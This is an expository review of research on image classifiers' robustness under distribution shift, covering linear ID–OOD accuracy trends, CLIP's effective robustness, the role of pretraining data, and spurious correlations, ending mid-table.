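Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These included artificial alterations, such as blur and simulated fog, and seven natural shifts that used unmodified images. The baseline came from 78 standard models trained only on the usual ImageNet training set, without special measures for robustness. A straight line closely fit their accuracies on the logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale. Its R², the share of variation in OOD accuracy the line explains, rounded to 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and was 0.95 on ObjectNet. The lowest R² was 0.83, on a small set of video frames whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

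Few models were well above the line. Training against noise or deliberate attacks rarely helped with natural shifts. Training on far more data was the main exception, but the gains were mostly small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. A network trained on Google's private collection of 300 million images had −0.23. Another trained on the same collection had 1.1, meaning its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6. The gains were much larger on the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R, at up to 29.1 points, but they also varied from model to model.

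Miller and colleagues extended the approach to more than 3,000 models and to tasks other than ImageNet.

| Task data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set made in imitation of the original | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
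| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, even logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as modern networks. Stopping training early, changing a network's size or using as little as 1% of the training images moved a model only along the line. More data of the same kind therefore raised OOD accuracy only as much as the rise in ID accuracy would predict.

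A small theoretical model suggests why such lines appear. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and that the inputs of each class form a bell curve with standard deviation σ around the point yμ, in a space of d dimensions. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes σ to γσ. For a linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1, it follows that

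**Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ · Δ).**

The first term gives the same straight line for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so θ · Δ is only about 1/√d and the classifier stays close to the line.

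Pretraining can change this if the pretraining data contain information about the shift. For example, if α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 84% ID accuracy should have about 76% OOD accuracy. But if pretraining has turned its weights towards Δ, so that θ · Δ = 0.3, and β/γσ = 2, its OOD accuracy is about 90%.

The effect of pretraining depended on the task. Pretraining on ImageNet and then fine-tuning raised both ID and OOD performance on all three tasks that Miller and colleagues examined. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned models were further up the same line as the models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they formed a separate, higher line. Ramanujan and colleagues later reproduced both iWildCam lines, using macro F1.

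Miller and colleagues conjecture that the difference has to do with viewpoint. ImageNet contains objects photographed from many angles, while the camera-trap data may cover only a limited range, so pretraining could make models more tolerant of changes in viewpoint than the task data alone can. That tolerance would help little with satellite images, which are always taken from above. The conjecture fits the formula, but they did not test it. The size of the camera-trap gain is also uncertain, because the baseline line fits poorly (R² = 0.536) and the fine-tuned models' line moved with the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Pretraining did raise accuracy on the later satellite images, but by no more than the improvement on the earlier ones would predict.

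### Where the trend fails

Some shifts produce no clear linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, a classifier has to detect tumours in tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. ImageNet pretraining did not tighten the relationship. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, meaning the same pattern of variation across pixels, R² rose to 0.93, as their theoretical model predicts.

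ImageNet-A was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the line relating ImageNet-A accuracy to ImageNet accuracy bends sharply around that model's level. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so a steep rise on this set is not evidence of unusual robustness.

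OOD accuracy can also fall as ID accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant input features, can be enough to cause this. A model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to irrelevant features, and it makes errors when those features change.

A strong overall trend can also hide a reversal within part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 2,980 networks, some pretrained and some not, on pictures from three camera traps in the Terra Incognita data and tested them on 6,122 pictures from a fourth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89. To find pictures that broke this pattern, they gave each test picture a weight between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent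 to make the correlation as low as possible for a fixed number of pictures. On 1,000 of the pictures, the correlation was −0.77, so networks that did better on the training cameras tended to do worse on these pictures. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest included daytime pictures of bobcats in the centre of the frame.

An average can hide this. Suppose a weaker model gets 50% of the easy OOD pictures right and 40% of the awkward ones, while a stronger model gets 70% and 20%. If 16% of the pictures are awkward, the overall scores are 48.4% and 62%. The stronger model looks better under the shift, though it is right only half as often on the awkward pictures.

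A search like this could have picked out chance patterns, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on networks not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the most frequently misclassified pictures, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The reversal also persisted, though more weakly, when the search and test networks came from different families.

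The reversed group contained 55,000 of the 71,433 chest X-rays, but only 250 of the 3,929 sketches that serve as OOD images in PACS. Automatic descriptions of what the selected photographs had in common were inconsistent, so users can't yet predict which images will behave this way. A pretrained model above the overall line may therefore still do badly on a particular group, such as the infrared images.

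### CLIP without training on the task

Zero-shot CLIP models, which had never trained on ImageNet's labels, departed much further from the ImageNet trend. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, compares them with the models from the survey by Taori and colleagues on seven natural shifts. The best zero-shot CLIP model was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-101, which makes five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. The CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

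Part of CLIP's advantage comes from class names that can be changed to suit each dataset. One video dataset has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks. To predict it with an ordinary ImageNet model, researchers have to combine the model's scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, whereas with CLIP they can use the word "person". Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets.

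The OpenAI researchers then trained a linear head for CLIP on ImageNet. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. The largest losses were on ImageNet-R (4.7 points) and ObjectNet (3.8), with smaller ones on ImageNet-Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9). Accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates ImageNet. The backbone was frozen, so feature distortion cannot be the cause. A new head can evidently learn enough patterns specific to ImageNet to remove most of the effective robustness. With 16 labelled pictures per class, the head matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was already less robust.

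*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models lose some robustness when the whole model is fine-tuned on ImageNet, but keep a significant part of their advantage over standard models. This advantage seems to be confined to natural distribution shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP is generally no more robust than standard models on other kinds of shift.

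CLIP differs from standard models in both its training data and its use of language. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separates these factors by comparing CLIP-style models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs with ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy on most natural shifts, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Training with captions is therefore not enough to produce CLIP's robustness, and the web data probably matter more.

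### Resemblance to the pretraining data

Web data can contain copies of the test images, but these copies explain little of the benefit of training on such data. OpenAI's researchers looked for duplicates of the test images of 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. They estimated that the overlap had raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any dataset. However, a pretraining set can also contain images that closely resemble the test images without being copies.

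Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this possibility on LAION, the public collection of captioned web images. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP features. CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a near-copy.

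This correlation doesn't show that the similar pictures cause the high accuracy, since common objects drawn in a common style may also be easier to classify. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP from scratch after removing every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.21% to 44.78%. A standard ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

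The retrained model had still seen many drawings, though. Removing a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, and CLIP may be able to combine the two. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls it domain contamination when the pretraining data contain the test set's style, even if they lack its particular pictures. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions such as drawings and paintings. They found that in an earlier dataset, pruned of close matches to six ImageNet test sets, at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were still renditions.

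They then put together a training set of 57 million natural images. A CLIP model trained only on these did markedly worse on renditions, and they conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. "Illusion" is too strong if it implies that CLIP only memorised its test images, which the 2023 experiment rules out. The two results are compatible if CLIP can recognise a new object in a familiar style but has much more trouble with a new style.

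Both experiments tested CLIP without task training. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether the influence of pretraining persists after fine-tuning. They worked with domain generalization, in which a model trains on several known domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and is then tested on one it has not trained on, such as sketches. Similarity to the nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly in this setting. They proposed that what matters is how well the pretrained model already connects an image with its correct label. Their alignment score is

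**cosine(features of the image, features of the text "a photo of a [correct class]"),**

measured before fine-tuning. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, since many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. They split the rest at 0.21. The table gives accuracy averaged over five datasets, with the Terra Incognita camera traps shown separately.

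| Model | Well matched (%) | Poorly matched (%) | Camera traps, well matched (%) | Camera traps, poorly matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| LP-FT | 72.0 | 47.7 | 40.9 | 23.1 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 63.5 | 19.9 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 24.9 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.4 | 83.2 |

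CLIPood averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights and constrains the model's outputs, while MIRO keeps the features close to CLIP's. The 12 methods and combinations in the comparison averaged between 70.6% and 84.7% on well-matched images and between 45.8% and 57.2% on poorly matched ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the backbone learned in pretraining and learn few new features that carry over to other domains.

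The poorly matched images are also inherently harder. The model in the last row, which was trained on examples from the target domain, was 15.2 points less accurate on them than on the well-matched images, compared with a drop of 27.6 points for CLIPood. CLIPood trailed that model by 6.3 points on well-matched images and 18.7 points on poorly matched ones, so difficulty explains only part of CLIPood's drop. The split also exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because Teterwak and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.21 after seeing that accuracy began to rise there.

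An image can have a low alignment score because the object is small or the scene contains several things, even if the pretraining data included similar pictures. The score roughly measures how easily zero-shot CLIP recognises the image, so the finding is that fine-tuning seldom leads to good performance on images that the pretrained model handled badly. Camera traps are a partial exception, since fine-tuning improved on zero-shot CLIP in both groups, but every method still performed far worse than the model trained on the target camera.

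People who deploy classifiers and people who study generalization can reasonably disagree about whether success on data similar to the pretraining data counts as robustness. Someone who deploys a classifier of drawings needs it to work on drawings, whether or not the backbone was pretrained on many of them. The main reason to use a pretrained model is to supply what the task data lack. But for a researcher, a high score on drawings is weak evidence that a method can handle unseen domains if the pretraining data included many drawings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights, which may already carry information about that domain.

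Some deployment data resemble little on the web. Zero-shot CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which was worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. OpenAI's researchers found almost no similar images in CLIP's pretraining data. High accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore good evidence that a model will handle drawings, but weak evidence that it will handle infrared photos of partly hidden animals.

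### What a survey cannot separate

A survey can show that a group of models lies above the line, but it can't isolate the cause, because it compares models that other people built for other purposes and that differ in several ways at once. The two networks that used Google's 300 million images differ by 1.3 points in effective robustness, but they also differ in architecture (one is a ResNet-101, the other an EfficientNet) and in training method. CLIP differs from a standard ResNet in its data, its training objective and often its size.

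Effective robustness also depends on the choice of baseline. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 images without further training, restricting their predictions to the matching classes. These classifiers formed their own line above the one for models trained on CIFAR-10, and zero-shot CLIP fell between the two. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore positive compared with models trained on CIFAR-10, but negative compared with the ImageNet models, which, like CLIP, had not been trained on the task.

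## Experiments that change the pretraining data or the kind of shift

Two groups investigated why some pretrained models lie above the line, using experiments that varied fewer things at once than a survey does. Ramanujan and colleagues changed the pretraining data and kept the task the same, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the same pretrained models under different kinds of shift.

### What a camera-trap model needs from its pretraining data

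Ramanujan and colleagues chose iWildCam because Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining improved robustness most on that dataset. They pretrained several standard networks, such as ResNet, DenseNet and AlexNet, on each altered dataset for 90 epochs (passes through the data), then fine-tuned them on iWildCam. For each pretraining dataset, they plotted macro F1 at new cameras against macro F1 at known cameras to get a trend line, where a higher line means greater effective robustness. They compared these lines with the known lines for training from scratch and for pretraining on all of ImageNet.

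Each line includes networks from different stages of fine-tuning, so it would be misleading if effective robustness changed during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues had found that, on other tasks, effective robustness was high midway through fine-tuning and lower by the end. Ramanujan and colleagues found no trend in effective robustness over 12 epochs on iWildCam.

Another worry is that the networks trained from scratch needed more training, which would exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) makes this unlikely. It reports on a network trained from scratch on iWildCam for 300 epochs, until it classified 93% of its training pictures correctly. Its F1 score at new cameras levelled off at around 10% after about 100 epochs, while its score at known cameras reached 29%. The pretrained ResNet-50 of Koh and colleagues scored 31.0% at new cameras and 47.0% at known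 ones, though the two set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison.

The number of pretraining images had the largest effect. Ramanujan and colleagues drew random subsets of up to 150,000 images from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, with equal numbers from each of 1,000 classes. Smaller subsets gave lower lines. Networks pretrained on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number of camera-trap pictures used for fine-tuning, were still clearly above those trained from scratch, but the advantage disappeared at 5,000 images, or five per class.

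The detail of the labels mattered less. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy of word meanings, so the researchers could merge them into broader ones. Going from 1,000 classes to 232 lowered the line slightly, and reducing them to 85 and then 37 made no further difference. The line dropped again at 17 classes, but even with five, the networks remained well above those trained from scratch. Merging iNaturalist's 5,089 species into 13 broad groups also lowered its line. A large archive of images with only rough labels can therefore still provide some of the benefit, although finer labels also tended to raise the F1 scores themselves.

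Most surprisingly, the content of the pretraining images made little difference. Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained one set of networks on ImageNet's 400 or so animal classes and another on its 600 or so classes of inanimate objects, using about 600,000 images for each. The task was to recognise animals, but both sets fell on roughly the same line, and the animal-trained networks had only slightly higher F1 scores. Some photographs of objects also contain animals, but this can't explain much, because in a sample of 20,000 ImageNet validation images with several expert-checked labels each, only 1.1% had both animal and object labels. The researchers suggest that any sufficiently varied set of classes teaches a network to ignore the same irrelevant differences between pictures.

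A recent wildlife experiment had a similar result, at least for ordinary accuracy. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, trained ResNet-50s to recognise 17 kinds of animal in Kenyan camera-trap pictures. Pretraining on ImageNet greatly reduced the number of epochs they needed. Extra pretraining on camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti reduced it further but did not improve accuracy. The Serengeti set had only 700 pictures for each of 16 species, and the test pictures came from the same Kenyan project as the training pictures, so the experiment does not show whether a large wildlife collection would help at new sites.

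Ramanujan and colleagues also varied the diversity of the pretraining images while holding their number fixed. Whether they used 60,000 images or 300,000, it made no difference to robustness if they took four times as many classes or four times as many images per class. In another test, they trained networks on 16 broad classes, such as birds and furniture, and filled each from 4, 8 or 12 of ImageNet's original classes. The added variety again made no difference, and a similar test on iNaturalist gave the same result. But even the least varied of these ImageNet sets drew on 64 original classes, so the result shows that more variety adds little beyond a moderate level. The researchers note that it would not hold in an extreme case, such as a dataset made by repeating one image.

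### Artificial images and much larger datasets

Ramanujan and colleagues also tested whether the pretraining images need to be photographs, using FractalDB, a set of computer-generated fractals in 1,000 classes. Networks pretrained on fractals were more robust than those trained from scratch, but much less robust than networks pretrained on the same number of photographs. Using ten times as many fractals did not make up the difference.

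Realistic artificial images did better. Ramanujan and colleagues used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to make 150,000 pictures of ImageNet's classes, with 80 prompts per class. These worked as well as 150,000 real photographs from ImageNet or iNaturalist, but at 1.2 million images the generated set fell slightly behind. The researchers suspect that additional generated images stop adding useful variation because the objects are too neatly centred and the backgrounds too uncluttered. So pretraining images should look like natural scenes, even if it matters little what the scenes contain.

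Their main conclusion, that quantity is the dominant factor, seems to hold only up to a point. They also fine-tuned CLIP models on iWildCam, some pretrained on 15 million captioned images and others on 400 million. All of these fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The extra data could raise F1 at both known and new cameras, but it did not add effective robustness. Quantity evidently mattered between 5,000 and roughly a million images, but not obviously beyond that. CLIP also differs from the other networks in its training method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

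The findings apply only partly to other tasks. On the satellite images of FMoW, ImageNet pretraining doesn't produce a separate line. Ramanujan and colleagues then tried DomainNet, which has pictures of the same classes in several styles, including photographs, sketches and infographics. They trained on each style and tested on each of the others. For most pairs of styles, networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks trained from scratch shared a line. The clearest exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches.

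The researchers repeated two of their tests on that pair. Merging ImageNet's classes into 232 had only slightly reduced the gain in effective robustness on iWildCam, but here it removed nearly all of it. Subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 images all gave about the same gain, much smaller than the full dataset's. As on iWildCam, 5,000 images gave none. Both effects were therefore in the same direction as on iWildCam, but practitioners shouldn't treat 25,000 images or five classes as general thresholds.

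### Why CLIP is more robust

The low importance of diversity appears to conflict with the leading explanation of CLIP's robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues examine five possible causes: the training set size, the kind of images in it, the training captions, the text prompts used in classification, and the contrastive loss. They conclude that the images are the main cause, because they are more diverse than ImageNet's.

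They ruled out dataset size because earlier surveys had found that training on a random part of a dataset moves a model along the line, not off it. To test the effect of captions, they needed photographs with both class labels and natural text. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. The text for 94% of these images contains the name of the image's class. As described earlier, training on this text instead of the labels did not make models more robust.

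Half a million captions may be too few to teach a model much about language, so Fang and colleagues gave the new model the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, and to 38.3% when they kept the text network frozen, but effective robustness did not improve in either case.

They also ran the converse experiment, keeping the web images and removing nearly all of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They started from a backbone trained on the photographs alone with SimCLR, a contrastive self-supervised method, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

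| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on YFCC-15M with full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR on the same images, then ordinary classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The model without a language network was nearly as accurate as CLIP and about as robust. An ordinary classifier trained on 60% of the captioned ImageNet photographs did better on ImageNet, at 41.2%, but averaged 17.0% on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Adding ImageNet-A would lower that average.

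Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the difference either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of class names and phrases. Some raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by lowering its accuracy, and mixing its predictions with random guesses also raises one while lowering the other. Models trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet's own images had little or no effective robustness.

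These experiments are good evidence that the training images matter more than the captions. They are weaker evidence that diversity itself matters, because Fang and colleagues compared whole datasets instead of varying diversity within one. ImageNet and YFCC differ in many other ways, including how people chose the photographs. Most of the models were also far less accurate than OpenAI's best CLIP, which gets about 76% on ImageNet without task-specific training. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

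The conflict with the wildlife results is probably only apparent. Drawings and unusual views are common on the web and rare in ImageNet, so replacing ImageNet with web images adds the kinds of images that several ImageNet test sets contain. Ramanujan and colleagues mostly rearranged photographs within one collection, and more breeds of dog or kinds of chair don't prepare a network for an infrared picture of an antelope. On this reading, extra variety helps when it covers the shift the model will face, which would also explain why CLIP's web data made no visible difference to effective robustness on iWildCam.

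### The same models under different shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined a similar puzzle on ImageNet by comparing 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models with a baseline fitted to 78 models trained from scratch. The pretrained models varied widely, and the largest had a billion weights and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Several had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2. Since a thousandfold increase in data helped so much more on one shift than on the other, the small gains on ImageNet-V2 are probably due to the nature of that shift.

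A theorem for logistic regression suggested that pretraining should help with new kinds of input but not with misleading patterns in the task data. To test this on real networks, the researchers who proved it altered ImageNet in four ways. Some of these changes tint the image by replacing each pixel with a mixture of 75% of the original and 25% of some colour.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Kind of shift | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
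|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | All have a random colour | In-support | Close to zero |
| Label shift | 500 of the classes make up only 20% of the images | Those classes make up 80% | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random colour | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

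The two tint experiments share the same pretrained models and both test on randomly tinted pictures from the same 1,000 classes. They differ only in their training images. Pretraining helps a network trained without tinted pictures, but if the network has learned to associate a colour with a class, pretraining helps no more than the network's ordinary accuracy predicts.

The pretrained models were CLIP and AugReg, both vision transformers of the same size as the baseline. To save computation, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained only one baseline transformer from scratch and tested it at many points between epochs 50 and 85, which gave a narrower baseline than the 78 models in their first comparison. They chose the learning rate that gave the best ID accuracy, as an engineer without shifted data would. With a very low learning rate or very few epochs, a model that started from a zero-shot head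 kept some effective robustness even under the spurious tint. But this model differed little from zero-shot CLIP, and its accuracy was generally lower on both ID and shifted data.

### Familiar and novel images within natural shifts

Artificial shifts are convenient because their designer knows what has changed. For natural ones, Cohen-Wang and colleagues relied on the sorting classifier mentioned earlier. They trained it on 100,000 ImageNet images and those of a shifted set, and used its output to calculate, for each image x,

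**likelihood ratio = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(shifted | x)] × [number of shifted images / number of ImageNet images].**

The ratio compares how likely the image is under each distribution, and the last factor corrects for the unequal sizes of the two datasets. Images with a ratio of at least 0.2 went into the in-support group. Suppose the classifier gives a sketch a 10% chance of being from ImageNet. There are 50,889 sketches, so the ratio is (0.1 / 0.9) × (50,889 / 100,000), or about 0.06. This is below 0.2, so the sketch counts as out-of-support.

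On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pretrained models had much more effective robustness on novel-looking images than on familiar-looking ones. Novel images also tend to be harder, which leaves more room for improvement, so the researchers reweighted the novel images to match the familiar ones in difficulty, measured by how many baseline models got each image wrong. This narrowed the difference, but most of the pattern remained.

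The familiar groups contain only 162 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 renditions. A single model's accuracy on 162 images has a standard error of up to 4 points, and averaging over 55 models doesn't remove this error because they are all tested on the same images. The natural shifts are therefore weaker evidence for the rule than the artificial ones.

ImageNet-V2 fits this account less well. The classifier put 8,080 of its 10,000 photographs in the out-of-support group, yet pretrained models had very little effective robustness on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2's images are too similar to ImageNet's for novelty to cause the errors, and that the new set may simply contain harder pictures. This is plausible, since people have trouble telling its two groups apart by eye. But it means that pretraining won't necessarily help on an out-of-support image.

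The DomainNet results lead to the same qualification. A change from photographs to sketches is plainly out-of-support, yet ImageNet pretraining did not put models on a separate line for most pairs of styles. The rule is best read as a necessary condition for pretraining to help. Pretraining can help a model extrapolate to new kinds of input if it has taught the model something relevant to them, but it does not correct biases in the task data.

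### Dealing with the bias separately

If this is right, an engineer who faces both problems needs a separate remedy for bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested pretraining combined with such a remedy on FMoW, where the classifier must handle both later years and regions that are rare in the training data. They used Deep Feature Reweighting, a method by Kirichenko and colleagues that retrains only the last layer on data in which every group, here each region of the world, counts equally.

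Starting from CLIP and reweighting the last layer each gave some effective robustness over ResNet-50s trained from scratch, and combining them gave the most. The researchers also compared the images each remedy corrected, meaning those that the baseline usually got wrong and the new model usually got right over 64 runs. The two sets overlapped little, and the combined model corrected most of the images in each.

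This fits the idea that the two remedies address different failures, but the images used to retrain the last layer came from a validation set that was itself out of distribution, so some of the benefit could have come from these newer examples and not from weighting the regions equally. The gain from pretraining also seems at odds with Miller and colleagues' finding that pretraining adds no effective robustness on FMoW. However, they studied ImageNet pretraining, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues used CLIP and measured performance on the worst region.

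A CIFAR-10 version allowed tighter control. In 80% of the training images, the tint matched the class. The test images had random tints and a black border that was absent from training. The researchers combined CLIP pretraining with random tints on all the training images, which removes the shortcut. This combination had the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness. The sets of images that the two methods corrected overlapped more than on FMoW, as expected when every test image has both a random tint and a border.

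Another remedy is to collect unbiased task data. Collecting a large dataset can be too expensive, but a pretrained model may need only a small one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A classifier trained to recognise blond hair can therefore use gender as a shortcut. They measured its accuracy on whichever of four groups it classified least accurately: blond women, other women, blond men or other men.

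Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness over training from scratch. The researchers then took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to change blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. They discarded any changes outside the hair, so each photograph and its edited copy differed almost only in hair color. CLIP fine-tuned on 64 of these images (32 originals and 32 edited copies) had high accuracy and was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

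The 64 images contained no men, but the pretrained model generalized to men better than models trained from scratch on the same kind of data. The models trained from scratch were also robust relative to their accuracy, but they were much less accurate, even with many more examples. Sixty-four unedited portraits of women, half of them blond, also worked well, though not as well as the edited pairs.

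Part of this success may come from the small amount of fine-tuning. The CLIP model began with a zero-shot head for "blond" and "non-blond", so it could already do the task without having seen CelebA's bias, and fine-tuning on 64 images may not have changed it much. The earlier tint experiment showed that light fine-tuning from such a start preserves robustness. Fine-tuning on 64 randomly chosen portraits, with the bias left in, would help separate the effect of light fine-tuning from that of unbiased data. The unbiased data did contribute, because models trained on it from scratch also gained effective robustness.

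### When the training data contain counterexamples

A serious objection to the claim that pretraining doesn't help with misleading patterns is that few patterns hold in every example. If 95% of the cats in a training set are indoors, the other 5% show that a cat can be outdoors, and a pretrained model may learn more from them than a model trained from scratch. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained language models coped better with spurious correlations because they generalised better from the few counterexamples.

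Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that this is also extrapolation, because when counterexamples are very rare, a shift that makes them common is close to an out-of-support shift, and pretraining helps the model extend what it learned from the few it saw. They had already seen a sign of this when they varied the share of training images with a class-specific tint. The average effective robustness of the pretrained models stayed near zero until the share reached 90%, and then it rose. They think pretraining helps only to a limited extent in such cases and doesn't remove the bias.

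The reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule less precise. In-support and out-of-support become the ends of a scale, and the theory doesn't specify where on that scale pretraining starts to help. Rarity also can't be the only factor. At a 90% share, about one training image in ten still had a random tint. In CelebA only one man in fifty is blond, yet pretraining added very little there. In practice, an engineer whose data contains a strong but imperfect shortcut can't use the rule to predict whether pretraining will bring a small gain or none.

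*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) later tested the case of rare counterexamples in a larger experiment. The researchers built training sets from five image datasets with several labelled attributes, such as shape, colour and size. Some training sets had a spurious correlation, some had few examples of certain attribute values, some left certain values out, and some combined several of these shifts. In the training sets with a spurious correlation, 1% of the images were counterexamples. The researchers trained about 19 methods and network designs both from scratch and from ImageNet weights.

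Pretraining raised accuracy for every method and every kind of shift, including spurious correlation. For a plain ResNet-18, average accuracy over all the shifts and datasets rose from 62.4% to 81.5%. For a ResNet-50, average accuracy on the natural shifts of iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 rose from 52.6% to 67.8%.

Jeon and colleagues' results don't establish whether pretraining gives effective robustness against bias, although they appear to contradict the rule. The figures are plain accuracies, with no correction for how much better the pretrained models were on ordinary data. The correction matters because the artificial training sets were tiny. The one made from CelebA had 227 images, of which about two were counterexamples. With so few images, pretraining would be expected to raise accuracy on every kind of data.

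Another of their comparisons supports the rule. Spurious correlation was the hardest of the shifts, and when it was present, most of the pretrained and fine-tuned models did worse than zero-shot models such as CLIP, which had never trained on the biased data. When attribute values were only rare or missing, most of the fine-tuned models did better than the zero-shot ones. Pretraining is therefore useful under either kind of shift, but fine-tuning on biased data can do more harm than good.

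### Biases that come from the pretraining data

A zero-shot model avoids the biases of the task data but can have biases of its own. Without fine-tuning, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public image-text models on CelebA's hair colours and on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can point to the wrong answer. They scored each model on its worst group and calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated.

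| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
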